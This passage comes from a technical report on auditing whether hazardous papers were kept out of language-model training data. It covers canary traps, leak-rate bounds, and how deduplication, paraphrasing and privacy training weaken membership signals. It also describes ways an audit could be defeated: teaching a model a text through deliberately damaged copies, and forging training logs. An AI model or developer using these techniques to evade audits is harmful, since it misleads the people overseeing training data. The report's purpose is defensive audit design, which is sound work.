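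In a harder test, the team had the fine-tuned model write 100,000 emails, trained a second model on those, and looked for the original canaries in the second model. With ten copies of each canary in the fine-tuning data and a 1% false positive rate, they detected 32.7% of the canaries generated at a temperature of 2.0, 12.3% of those that were real Enron emails and 2.4% of those made of random tokens. With three copies, they detected at most 2.8% of any canary type they tried. Ten copies of 3,000 canaries made up 6.4% of the fine-tuning data, a share that no developer would accept in pretraining.

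### A lower bound where an auditor needs an upper bound

A privacy audit that detects nothing proves very little. If 50 of 100 guesses are correct, the audit shows only that ε is at least 0, which is true of any training run. The run may have revealed nothing, or the auditor may have used weak canaries. Weak canaries led Panda and colleagues to a lower bound of 0 when they trained a small GPT-2 model on each canary about once, with a guarantee of ε = 4. With the same guarantee and about ten exposures to each canary, the lower bound was 0.91.

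Mitchell and colleagues found a similar gap between canaries when they trained a smaller Gemma model with so little noise that its formal guarantee was practically worthless. The high-temperature canaries showed substantial memorisation, but the older types gave weaker signals that an auditor might have found reassuring. They describe a low result in such an audit as necessary but often insufficient for privacy.

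In a privacy audit, the auditor knows from the coin flips which canaries went into training and measures how much the model reveals about them. In an audit of a hazard filter, nobody outside the company knows which canaries went in, and the auditor wants an upper limit on their number. To set that limit, the auditor must first measure how well the test detects canaries that certainly did go in.

### Traps through the filter and controls around it

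None of these privacy audits examined a hazard filter. The design proposed below combines their random assignment with the formula epidemiologists use to declare a herd free of infection.

The auditor writes a batch of trap documents of the same kind and gives each its own random canary. A random draw splits the batch in two. The developer puts one group, the traps, into the raw data, where they go through the hazard filter like any other document. The developer adds the other group, the positive controls, after the filter, so they certainly reach training. Once the model is trained, the auditor applies the rank test to every canary.

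The share of controls that the test flags is its power, and the share of traps that it flags is the flag rate. Putting the leak rate in place of prevalence in the epidemiologists' formula and solving for it gives:

leak rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (power − false positive rate)

Suppose there are 500 traps, the false positive rate is 1%, and the test flags 60% of the controls. It also flags 5 of the traps, exactly the number to expect if the filter removed all 500. But 5 flags could also occur if a few traps had leaked. To allow for this, the auditor finds the highest flag rate at which 5 or fewer flags would still occur 5% of the time, which is about 2.1%. The 95% upper limit on the leak rate is then:

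(2.1% − 1%) / (60% − 1%) = 1.9%

At most about nine of the 500 traps (1.8%) leaked. An auditor who wants a tighter limit needs many more traps, because false positives make the count uncertain. With 5,000 traps and 50 flags, the limit would be about 0.45%.

Suppose the test flags only 5% of the controls and everything else stays the same. The limit becomes 1.1/4, or 27.5%. The auditor could easily see only 5 flags even if the developer had trained on 137 of the 500 traps, because the test would miss about 130 of the 137.

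The next table shows what the same 5 flags among 500 traps would mean at other levels of power. Four rows use the detection rates that Panda and colleagues reported for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

| Canary | Power | Upper limit on the leak rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| First example | 60% | 1.9% |
| New token, fine-tuning | 49.6% | 2.3% |
| New token, trained as in pretraining | 13.2% | 9.0% |
| Second example | 5% | 27.5% |
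| Random token, fine-tuning | 4.2% | 34% |
| Random token, trained as in pretraining | 0.8% | none |

If the power is 2.1% or less, the result is compatible with a filter that removed nothing, so the test sets no limit on the share of documents that got through. If the developer trained with differential privacy at ε = 1 and used one copy of each document, the power could not exceed 2.7%, and 5 flags could not lower the limit below about 64%.

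### Measuring power with known insertions

Developers can also insert documents deliberately to correct benchmark scores when some of the questions have leaked into training, as Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*. The developer "spikes" the data with some benchmark questions at known rates, and uses them to learn how a membership score relates to the chance that the model memorised a question. The developer then corrects the benchmark score by giving less weight to questions that the model probably memorised.

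The team simulated this with the Hubble models, which come in pairs trained with and without inserted questions. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, questions inserted once gave an AUC between 0.52 and 0.56. The loss on questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had an AUC of 0.72 after 16 copies and 1.00 after 64 or 256. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.54 corresponds to a power of about 1.4% at a 1% false positive rate, and 0.72 to about 7%. In the example with 500 traps, canaries as hard to detect as these questions would set no limit after one copy and a limit of about 19% after 16.

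Wei and colleagues needed no more than ten examples to calibrate their simpler scores, and the calibration often transferred from one dataset to another. Ten is too few for a leak-rate limit, because if the test flags 6 of 10 controls, its true power could be as low as 26%. Allowing for this uncertainty as well as for chance among the traps, at 95% confidence overall, raises the limit in the first example from 1.9% to about 5%. If the test flags 120 of 200 controls instead, the limit is about 2.5%.

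### What the leak-rate limit assumes

The calculation assumes that a leaked trap is as easy to detect as a control. The random draw makes the text of the two groups comparable, but the developer must also train on both groups in the same way. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the test detected 79% of arXiv papers inserted eight times, but only 6% of those inserted once. If the controls had eight copies and a leaked trap had one, the auditor would report a limit of 1.4% instead of the correct 22%. The auditor can avoid this error by asking the developer to run the filter on one copy of each trap, then include eight copies of every trap that passes in the training data.

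The false positive rate must also be accurate. Privacy researchers only need to know that it is no higher than 1%, because they want to avoid false accusations. In this formula, overestimating the rate lowers the limit, which favours the developer. If the true rate were close to zero, all 5 flags would point to leaks, and the limit would be 3.5% instead of 1.9%. The rank test avoids this problem if the auditor draws each canary independently from its own set of candidates and no two candidates have the same loss. A canary absent from training then has exactly a k/N chance of being flagged.

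The filter's decisions about the traps also aren't independent. If the auditor wrote 500 traps from 50 templates, the filter might keep or remove all ten traps from a template together. The audit would then provide about as much evidence as 50 independent trials, rather than 500. Even with no flags in 50 independent trials, the limit would be about 8%.

Finally, the design needs the developer's cooperation, because only the developer can add the controls after the filter. The auditor should hand over the controls only once the filter has finished, because they would help the developer recognise the traps. The developer has little to gain from leaving the controls out, because that would lower the measured power and raise the limit. But the developer could make the filter look better by training on the controls more often than agreed.

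A developer that cooperates this far could also let the auditor read the filter's log to see which traps the filter removed. That would take less work and be far more precise than any test of the model. But the log covers only the data the filter processed. The developer might have trained on an older copy of the corpus, or added a data source later without filtering it. Testing the finished model can reveal such mistakes if they brought the traps back into the training data.

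## Hazardous knowledge without the document: paraphrases, near-duplicates and secondary sources

People who want hazardous papers kept out of training mostly care about whether the model can pass on what the papers say. Membership tests don't measure this directly, because a model may not learn the contents of a text it was trained on, or may learn them from other sources even if the text was left out.

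### Four combinations

Suppose a museum leaflet in an invented town says the town hall clock runs four minutes fast because a station master asked for this in 1911, so that people would stop missing their trains. Whether a model trained on the leaflet is a separate question from whether it can explain the clock.

| | The model can explain the clock | The model can't explain the clock |
|---|---|---|
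| Trained on the leaflet | The training data had many copies of the leaflet | The training data had one copy, which left only a faint trace |
| Not trained on the leaflet | The model learned the story from a local newspaper | The training data had neither the leaflet nor the story |

A membership test is meant to distinguish the rows (whether the leaflet was in the training data), and a knowledge test, such as a quiz about the clock, distinguishes the columns (whether the model knows its contents). If the leaflet were a dangerous protocol, the two mixed cases would cause trouble. In the top right, the developer's claim to have excluded the protocol is false, but the model has learned very little from the leak. One exposure in the OLMo 2 experiment made a typical token only about 2% more probable, which will seldom be enough for a model to produce a fact on request. In the bottom left, the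 claim is true, but the model knows the protocol anyway.

### Where one text ends and another begins

The table depends on an agreed definition of what counts as the leaflet. Researchers usually settle this with n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, use a strict rule that counts a text as a member of the training data if it shares at least one n-gram with any text in that data. A smaller n catches looser matches because less of the text has to be identical. They note that OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters when it checked GPT-4 for leaked test questions, while Meta used 8-token sequences for Llama 3.

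"The town hall clock runs four minutes fast" and "The station clock runs four minutes slow" share four words in a row. With n = 4, a model trained on the second sentence therefore counts as having trained on the first, although the second is about a different clock with the opposite fault. "In the square it is always a little later than you think" reveals much of what the first sentence says, but shares no four-word sequence with it.

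If n is small, almost every real paper would count as a member. Duan and colleagues found that 41.0% of the seven-word sequences in biomedical papers that Pythia had not trained on occur somewhere in its training data, which is about 80 of the 194 sequences in a 200-word passage.

Membership tests are also unreliable on near-duplicates of training passages. Duan and colleagues took passages that Pythia had trained on and replaced 5% of the tokens with words of similar meaning. They then applied thresholds that would flag 10% of genuine non-members as members. The loss test flagged only 2.5% of the altered arXiv passages and 2.3% of the altered Wikipedia passages, and the reference ratio flagged 4.0% and 8.2%. The altered passages looked less like training data than passages the model had never trained on, presumably because the substituted words were a little unnatural and the model assigned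 them lower probability.

An auditor working from a badly scanned paper could make the same mistake by accident. If each scanning error lowers one token's log-probability by 10, three errors in 1,000 tokens lower the average by 0.03, which is more than the average trace of 0.022 from the OLMo 2 experiment. Comparing against a reference model would offset much of this, since the errors would lower its log-probabilities too.

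Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found the opposite error in image classifiers. Their tests often labelled an image as a member when the model had trained on a similar image but not on that one. They imagine a trial in which an auditor accuses a company of training on private pictures, citing a test with a very low false positive rate. The company responds with pictures that closely resemble the private ones but that everyone agrees it never used. It can find them in another public dataset, generate them, or slightly alter an image the auditor has already called a non-member. The false positive rate on such pictures was up to several thousand times the rate on the whole dataset, and in the imagined trial the judge dismisses the case.

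Rezaei and Liu conclude that the tests can identify a group of similar items that the model has memorised, but not which of them the developer used. They compare this with forensic firearm matching. Examiners had a false positive rate of 0.02% when the right gun was always among the candidates, and 1.5% in a study where it might be missing.

Their evidence is about images, but the spillover to arXiv papers that nobody had inserted suggests that text behaves similarly. The two kinds of error are compatible because a clumsily altered copy contains words that any model would rate as unlikely, while a naturally written paper on the same subject contains words that training has just made more likely. An auditor who gets a high score for a virology paper should therefore run the same test on the most similar papers that the developer can't have used, and treat the score as evidence against the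 developer only if those papers score lower.

### How much an altered copy counts

Near-copies also strengthen the trace of the original. The altered copyright traps of Shilov and colleagues give a rough idea of how much.

The calculation converts each AUC with Φ⁻¹, as in the sample sizes for dataset inference:

worth of an altered copy = (Φ⁻¹(AUC with altered copies) − Φ⁻¹(AUC with one copy)) / (Φ⁻¹(AUC with exact copies) − Φ⁻¹(AUC with one copy))

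Altered copies with 4 of their 100 tokens replaced had about 85% of the effect of exact copies. This figure comes from converting the AUCs of 0.87 (altered copies), 0.59 (one exact copy) and 0.90 (exact copies) to standard normal quantiles, which gives (1.13 − 0.23)/(1.28 − 0.23). With a third of the tokens replaced, the effect was a little under a quarter of that of exact copies. Altered copies had more effect when the replacements suited the context than when they were random. The training data always included one exact copy, so the experiment doesn't show how much effect altered copies would have alone.

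Shilov and colleagues call this mosaic memory because the model pieces a passage together from overlapping fragments. They also found that, among passages that occur more than once in the Pile, almost 30% have at least one near-copy differing by four tokens or fewer, and 10% have as many near-copies as exact copies. A developer that deletes every exact copy of a paper may therefore leave much of its text in the data.

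### Deleting a text and training again

Liu and colleagues tested what such deletions achieve. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every document in its training data and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 passages. The team deleted these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

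When they deleted only exact matches of all 50 tokens, the new model still completed up to about 40% of the passages word for word. They then tried stricter filters, which deleted any stretch of text that shared a shorter sequence with one of the passages. With five-token sequences, the new model still completed about 1% of the passages, or some 1,500. But this filter also removed 31% of the training data, compared with 0.05% for the exact filter and 1.6% for a ten-token filter.

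Most of the text that survived the exact filter was dull, such as a genealogy website's invitation to help maintain the history of a surname, which the site repeats with other surnames. The team picked a few of these texts at random, searched the original data, and found near-copies of every one. The texts that survived the strictest filter were mostly patterns that a model can continue without having memorised them, such as counting in Roman numerals. The team found no case of a model creatively reinventing a deleted text.

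The 40% applies only to openings of web pages that a model had already recited once, not to recitation in general, and such openings are full of boilerplate. Bordt and Pawelczyk's deletion experiment also supports this. If a model completes a standard ethics statement from a virology paper, that is almost no evidence that the developer used the paper. Completing a long and unusual passage is better evidence, but the model could still have learned it from a near-copy.

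### Teaching a text that the data doesn't contain

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues deliberately taught models a text without including any long piece of it in the training data. Their main targets were three recent passages of about 250 tokens each: part of a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, a post on how language models split text into tokens, and part of a Google blog post about a quantum chip. For each passage, they made up to 2,000 damaged versions and fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on them.

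One way to damage the text was to replace tokens with random ones, at different positions each time. One version of the clock sentence might be "The town *piano* clock runs *seven* minutes fast" and another "The *lemon* hall clock *under* four minutes fast". No version contains the whole sentence, but every word appears in its proper place in most of them. Even the smallest model could recite its target exactly after training on versions in which about half the tokens were random. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case usually worked too, because "CLock" and "clock" are different tokens. Cutting the text into short overlapping pieces surrounded by random tokens mostly failed with 25-token pieces and worked for only some models with 100-token pieces. Larger models generally did better with all these methods.

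An honest developer is unlikely to create such data by accident, and the team failed to get the same effect from natural text. But the experiment shows that a developer could truthfully say that its data shares no long sequence with a paper that its model can recite. Liu and colleagues argue that a better measure of similarity wouldn't fix this, because the definition doesn't cover how the data was made. For example, only someone who has a text can produce 2,000 damaged versions of it.

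### Removing a subject

*Deep Ignorance* tests what happens to a model's knowledge when a developer removes a whole subject from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. In the first and much longer phase, the stricter and looser filters described earlier both used the same blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the documents. The filters differed only in the last phase.

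To measure knowledge, the team used the 1,273 multiple-choice questions of WMDP-Bio. A model can answer many of these correctly without any knowledge of biology: always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team gave three other models only the answer options and set aside the 405 questions that all three got right. They also ran a version that presented each option to the tested model separately. The option to which the model gave the highest probability, after a correction for length, counted as its choice.

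| Questions | Unfiltered | Stricter filter | Looser filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 that other models could guess | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The remaining 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| 1,076 asked without showing the options | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

Without the answer options, both filtered models scored at about the level of guessing. On the 868 harder questions, their margin over guessing was roughly half the unfiltered model's. That margin may come from general biology that the filter left in, or from skill at eliminating implausible answers. Extra practice on multiple-choice questions raised the scores of both the unfiltered model and the one with the looser filter by about two points and left the gap between them unchanged, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores. On a broad test of general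 knowledge, the stricter filter lowered the score by 1.7 points and the looser one by almost nothing.

The filter lowered these scores but wasn't perfect. On labelled papers and rewritten versions of them, the blocklist caught 98.0% of the hazardous documents. If it also missed 2% on the web, some hazardous documents went into training even under the stricter filter, and it would be false to claim that none did. Yet the model did no better than chance on the questions when it didn't see the options. This is the case in the top right of the clock table, but for a whole subject. The filter also removed a lot of harmless text, including an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic.

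Filtered models could still use hazardous information that someone gave them. The team wrote another 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the abstract first. An auditor should therefore turn off web search before a knowledge test, or a correct answer may come from a page the model has just read.

### What a knowledge score adds

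A knowledge test can pick up what a model learned from a paper, its translation, a lecture based on it and a forum post that explains it, so the auditor doesn't need the right version of the document. Suppose a filter removes 300 hazardous papers but misses 2,000 pages that discuss them. Membership tests on the papers could all correctly come back negative while the knowledge score stayed high. When the claim is that a kind of content was excluded, that score may be more informative than any number of tests on particular papers.

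To judge from a model's score whether its training data was filtered, an auditor needs the score of a model trained in the same way without the filter. For a commercial model, only the developer could provide such a model. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* got 52.8% on WMDP-Bio, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size, got 72.4%. An auditor who compared the two might conclude that the first had been filtered for hazardous content, but it scored lower because its developers had trained it on far less text.

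A low score can also come from a model whose knowledge is suppressed rather than missing. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, extra training that scrambles a model's internal response to hazardous text, to their unfiltered model. It then scored slightly lower than the filtered models on the multiple-choice questions. To tell suppression from absence, the team trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The effect of circuit breaking quickly wore off, while the filtered models' scores stayed low. An auditor with a model's weights could run the same test at little cost and without handling any hazardous text. A jump in the score would mean the model already had the knowledge, but if the score stays low, the knowledge may be missing or the suppression may be more durable.

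A high score is even weaker evidence about whether particular papers were excluded. Textbooks, safety manuals and news reports contain many of the answers, and a developer can train on all of them without breaking a promise to exclude those papers. An auditor could sort the questions by where the answers appear. If a model does well on textbook facts but no better than chance on facts the auditor can find only in specialist papers, the result is consistent with a claim to have excluded those papers. If it also does well on the specialist facts, the developer should be able to explain why, though the explanation may be that the model learned them from a review article.

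Nor can a quiz say much about one paper. Suppose that an auditor has an unfiltered comparison model and wants to detect the gap that O'Brien and colleagues found on the 868 questions, 43.2% against 34.7%. With a false positive rate of 5% and 80% power, and treating the two sets of answers as independent:

questions = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.432 × 0.568 + 0.347 × 0.653) / (0.432 − 0.347)²

This comes to about 400. Few papers contain 400 separate facts that appear nowhere else.

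### Defining "the same document"

A developer that says it excluded a paper should state how closely a text has to resemble the paper to count as the same document. Exact text matching is too narrow, because it would miss the LaTeX source of a paper known from its PDF, or a copy with different capitalisation. The developer and outside testers should both remove formatting and capitalisation before comparing texts.

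To identify near-copies, the developer and the auditor need to choose a sequence length and the share of a document's sequences that must match. Rules based on long sequences can easily miss copies with small edits. If someone changes every tenth word of a paper, the copy shares no 13-word sequence with the original, but it still shares 30% of the seven-word sequences. A rule based on seven-word sequences would have to count matches within a single training document, because stock phrases scattered across the corpus would otherwise make an ordinary biomedical paper look like a 41% copy. They could set the required share by measuring how much unrelated papers on the same subject overlap.

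The rule should apply to passages, not whole papers. A blog post that reproduces a 300-word protocol from a 6,000-word paper contains only 5% of the paper, but that protocol may be what made the paper hazardous.

No rule about shared words will catch a translation or a good paraphrase. For these, the definition can follow Liu and colleagues in considering how the data came to exist. The developer would state that neither it nor its suppliers used the paper to produce training text, whether as summaries, translations, exam questions or deliberately damaged copies. Developers can generate training text with other models, and a model asked to write exam questions from a hazardous paper would pass on its contents in new words. The developer can answer for text it made or ordered, but it can't know the origin of every page on the web. For web pages, the claim would therefore cover only copies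 and near-copies, and perhaps translations its filter can recognise.

The definition should exclude text written independently about the same facts, even though such text can make an excluded text familiar to the model, as with Harry Potter. A developer that wants to claim the model lacks hazardous knowledge should make that claim separately, naming the questions, the score and the unfiltered model it used for comparison.

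## Developer practices that weaken the evidence, and how an auditor can notice

Even when the developer and the auditor agree on what counts as the same document, several ordinary steps in building a model make it harder to detect that the document was in the training data. Developers take these steps to save computation, improve the model or protect privacy, so a negative result is not a sign of bad faith. But the auditor has to find out whether the test could have detected anything in this model.

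### Fewer copies and fewer passes

Developers remove duplicates partly because models tend to reproduce text that is repeated many times in their training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated text from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and searched it for passages from the training data. A passage that occurred ten times in the training data appeared in the generated text about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. Membership scores had an AUC of up to 0.90 on copied passages with many duplicates, but close to 0.5 on those with none.

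Kandpal and colleagues also compared two models trained on the same web corpus, one on the original version and one on a deduplicated version. The model trained on the deduplicated version reproduced about a twentieth as much training text as the other. Two of the three membership scores, including zlib, were clearly weaker on that model, but the score that used a reference model worked almost as well as it did on the other.

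Deduplication could make a notorious virology paper with eight copies nearly undetectable, since eight copies were much easier to detect than one in the OLMo 2 experiment. Two studies seem to contradict this. *AttenMIA* (2026), which introduces a test based on a model's internal attention signals, reports that deduplication "only marginally reduces" the success of tests on Pythia models, and Duan and colleagues had also found only a slight drop. The drops were probably small because these experiments average over ordinary documents, most of which had few duplicates to remove.

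An auditor may not notice deduplication by testing famous texts, which can still get high scores afterward because people quote and adapt them in many slightly different forms.

Training on the data only once also keeps traces faint. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes made a model reproduce training passages about three times as often. But training described as "a single pass" can still repeat some documents. Google's VaultGemma uses the same 13-trillion-token dataset as an earlier Gemma model, and Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) explain in *VaultGemma* that they sampled documents from each source according to a weight. They sampled each document fewer than three times for most sources, and at most seven times for any source.

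An outsider can't tell whether a leaked paper came from a source with a low or high weight. A few extra exposures to a paper can raise a test's power so much that the source's weight could matter more than the choice of test. A developer could tell the auditor the weight it gave to scientific papers without revealing any document.

### Privacy-preserving training

VaultGemma has 1 billion parameters, and its makers trained it with differential privacy from the start. To test for memorisation, they gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact or approximate matches, although every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had produced some.

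The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. By the limit on power described earlier, no test with a 1% false positive rate could detect more than about 7.4% of such sequences. But the guarantee weakens as a document gets longer. The limit rises to about 55% for a document that fills two sequences, and there is effectively no limit for a paper that fills eight. So an auditor might still detect a long paper in such a model's training data. Sinha and colleagues looked for recitation but did not run membership tests.

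This protection lowers the model's quality. VaultGemma scored 11.2 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while an ordinary Gemma model of the same size scored 39.8. *VaultGemma* describes the model's usefulness as comparable to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. A commercial developer is unlikely to accept this loss of quality in its best model, and one that did would probably advertise the protection.

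### Rewritten text

Some developers use language models to rewrite web text before training on it. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, measured how much paraphrasing weakens the trace of the original. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three passes, either on the original texts or on paraphrases, and then tested it with the originals. These are the results for biomedical papers when the team trained only a small set of added parameters:

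| Measure | Trained on the originals | Trained on paraphrases |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUC, loss | 0.645 | 0.549 |
| AUC, reference ratio | 0.857 | 0.674 |
| Power at 1% false positives, reference ratio | 19.0% | 7.2% |

With 7.2% power, a negative result lowers an auditor's suspicion only from 10% to 9.4%. When the team trained all of the model's parameters, the trace was stronger, and the AUC on paraphrased data stayed between 0.7 and 0.8. One pass of pretraining would presumably leave a much weaker trace.

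The model still learned from the paraphrases. Ertan and colleagues had other language models grade its answers to 325 questions, and it averaged 52.8 after training on the paraphrases, 49.5 after training on the originals and 47.8 before training on either. An auditor might therefore notice rewriting when a membership test on a paper is negative but the model answers questions about its contents well. But the model could also have learned those contents from a review article, and only the developer's records can show which source it was. The auditor should also ask whether the hazard filter ran before the rewriting, because a filter that ran only afterwards had to detect the paper from reworded text.

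Some synthetic text has no single original. For *The Canary's Echo* (2025), Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on short texts containing canaries, each repeated 12 times, and had it write a synthetic dataset. Using the model's log-probabilities, they detected invented canaries almost perfectly (AUC above 0.99). Using only the synthetic text, their best test had an AUC between 0.53 and 0.77. In a direct comparison, a canary had to be repeated 8 to 16 times as often to be as detectable from the synthetic text as from the model. A second model trained on that text could contain no more information about the canaries than the text did, so an auditor would find them at least as hard to detect from that model.

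The strangest canaries are the easiest to detect in a model but may leave no detectable trace in the text it writes. Meeus and colleagues did better with canaries that began like ordinary text and ended strangely, which raised the AUC on film reviews from 0.67 to 0.76. An auditor who expects a developer to use synthetic text should plant some canaries of this kind.

However, rewriting a text doesn't reliably remove its traces. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that membership may remain detectable in generated text, and that its method of rewriting texts one by one has no formal privacy guarantee.

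Machine-written text can also make the comparison documents unreliable, as it can in dataset inference. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (2025) finds that many membership tests unintentionally detect machine-written text. Leaked papers can therefore look excluded if the known non-members include machine translations or paraphrases.

### Further training and restricted interfaces

Post-training weakened the average trace only slightly in the OLMo 2 experiment. But a developer may also continue training a model for later releases, and an auditor might then detect a canary in one version and miss it in the next, even though the developer removed nothing from the data.

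If the interface doesn't return log-probabilities, any trace of the documents remains in the model, but the auditor can't measure it directly. Meeus and colleagues found that testing a model's generated text worked less well than testing the model itself, and the difference roughly indicates how much the auditor loses. An auditor who can choose the prompts might do better than their tests, which had only a fixed collection of generated text. The auditor knows about this restriction from the start but can't see deduplication or rewriting from outside.

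A developer could also hide a document's membership on purpose, and the test result might look just like the effect of these ordinary practices.

### Denying a positive result

Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, argue that a developer can plausibly deny having used a document even if the test detects it. The denial relies on a training log, which records the batches and the saved copies of the model so that anyone with the log can repeat a step and check the result. Because two different batches can change a model's parameters in nearly the same way, a developer might produce a false log that omits the disputed document but still leads to almost the same model.

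Such a log shows only that the model could have been trained without the item, not that the item was absent from training. Kong and colleagues consider this enough to raise reasonable doubt in court. They could produce acceptable logs for at least 98.8% of the images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They acknowledge that an unscrupulous developer could use such logs to defeat an auditor's valid claim.

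The argument is limited because the experiments used small image classifiers, which are far simpler to train than a large language model. The method also fails for items very different from the rest of the data, as canaries often are. Even with a false log, the developer would have to explain why the model assigns the published canary a higher probability than thousands of equally random alternatives. Kong and colleagues add that their results don't apply to audits that developers run internally before release.

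The denial also depends on how closely anyone checks the log. Repeating a training step on different hardware gives slightly different numbers because computers round intermediate results. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues measured these differences in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) and found that the errors in false logs were often several orders of magnitude larger. An auditor who accepts only normal rounding errors would therefore easily detect the existing forgeries.

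Suliman and colleagues report that Baluta and colleagues want verifiers to accept no error. Suliman's team agrees that this is possible with the original hardware and software, but considers it unrealistic as a general rule. The team suspects that producing an exact forgery may be computationally infeasible, but has not proved it.

This dispute also affects developers who offer a log as evidence that they excluded a paper. The paper's absence from the log is weak evidence until someone has repeated at least some of the training steps, which requires the batches, the saved models and suitable hardware.

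### Checking whether the signal is missing

The most direct check is a positive control that goes through the same processing as a leaked document. The trap design described earlier adds controls after the hazard filter. If the developer deduplicates or rewrites text before that point, the controls skip those steps and make the test look more sensitive than it is. The auditor can add a second set of controls by placing canaries in harmless documents that enter with the raw data and should pass the filter.

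Suppose the test flags 60% of the controls added after the filter but only 15% of the harmless documents that went through every processing step. In the earlier example, with 5 flags among 500 traps, the upper limit on the leak rate was 1.9%. Using the 15% figure raises it to 7.9%. The higher limit is safer to report unless the developer can show that the drop in detection came from a step that would not affect the traps.

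The pattern of results can also suggest a cause. The table below follows from the measurements above, but nobody has tested it as a diagnostic tool.

| What the auditor finds | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The test detects controls added after the filter but not those in the raw data | Deduplication, rewriting or another cleaning step |
| The test detects controls with eight copies but not those with one | Ordinary training in a single pass |
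| The test detects controls only in the model before post-training | Post-training |
| The test misses the controls, but the model can answer questions about their invented contents | Rewriting |
| The test misses all controls, and the model knows nothing about them | Privacy-preserving training, or controls that never reached the model |

The check in the third row requires access to the model before post-training. This access also avoids the problem of refusals. The auditor should run the same test on the model before and after post-training, because post-training can change which documents are easiest to detect.

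A developer that knows about all the harmless canaries could favour them, so some should be kept secret. The auditor can publish similar canaries on ordinary web pages without telling the developer, then compare their detection rate with that of the known controls. If the test detects the known controls much more often, the developer may have favoured them, or it may never have collected the pages containing the secret canaries. Records of which pages the developer collected would help distinguish these explanations.

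Records can also show how many copies of a document survived deduplication, how often the developer sampled it and whether a model rewrote it. The auditor can use the test to check the records. If the records list controls that the model trained on seven times but the test detects none of them, either the records or the test must be wrong.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a way to make such records harder to fake. During training, the software records fingerprints of the model and the data at each update, and it repeats a random sample of updates to check them. A verifier who has both the model and the training data can then check whether a particular text was absent from training. Such a verifier could already search the data for a hazardous document, so the main benefit is evidence that the model was trained on that data and nothing else. When only the weights are open,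 the system protects against undeclared additions, such as test questions, but can't be used to check that a text was absent. In tests on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, repeating 1% of the updates increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The system covers only training, so it can't show what happened to a document during earlier processing.

### The cost to an honest developer

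A missing signal also hurts a developer whose filter works. Suppose one developer's filter removed all 500 traps, while another developer never switched its filter on and trained on all of them. If the test flags 1% of documents whether or not the model trained on them, the auditor should expect 5 flags in both cases. The first developer therefore can't use the test to show that its filter worked.

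The developer can't fix this by training the finished model on controls, because recently added documents are easier to detect. To get useful evidence, the developer has to add the controls before training begins and keep a copy of the model from before post-training. The controls take up very little of the data. Two hundred documents of 1,000 tokens each, with eight copies of each, come to 1.6 million tokens, or about one token in six million for a model trained on 10 trillion.

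## Choosing tests for the access available and wording the finding

The choice of tests depends mainly on what the developer lets the auditor see. The table gives a rough guide to how useful each kind of access is, based on an example in which 400 hazardous papers are each matched with a paper that the developer certainly did not train on, and the two groups score exactly alike. The last column gives the highest share of the 400 hazardous papers that the developer could still have trained on, at 95% confidence.

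| What the auditor has | Tests this permits | Highest leak rate still possible |
|---|---|---:|
| Generated text only | N-gram coverage, recitation, questions about the papers' contents | about 80% at best |
| Log-probabilities | Loss, zlib, Min-K%, neighbours, the rank test for canaries, the reference ratio with an open model | 55% |
| Weights | The same, plus Min-K%++ and further training to look for suppressed knowledge | 55% |
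| An earlier checkpoint | The reference ratio with the checkpoint as reference | 30%, for late leaks only |
| The training recipe | The reference ratio with a retrained model | 12% |
| The corpus | Direct search | depends on the search |

The first three percentages use AUCs that Hallinan, Duan and their colleagues measured on open models. The next two use effect sizes from Banaei and colleagues, who measured a d of 0.27 with an earlier checkpoint as the reference and 0.68 with a retrained model. The experiments used different texts, so only large gaps between the percentages are informative.

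For most of the tests in OLMo-Detect, Shi and colleagues assumed that the auditor has log-probabilities but not weights, which they call grey-box access. Having the weights doesn't strengthen the trace, but it lets auditors run the tests on their own computers, so the developer can't see which canaries they are checking. The training-recipe row assumes that the developer trains the reference model or supplies its training data.

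### Searching the corpus

An auditor who can search the training data doesn't need to infer its contents from the model. One way to search it is to build an index. Shi and colleagues used infini-gram, a search system based on a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. All the places where "boiler room" occurs are therefore next to one another in the list. To find them, the program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, this takes about 43 steps.

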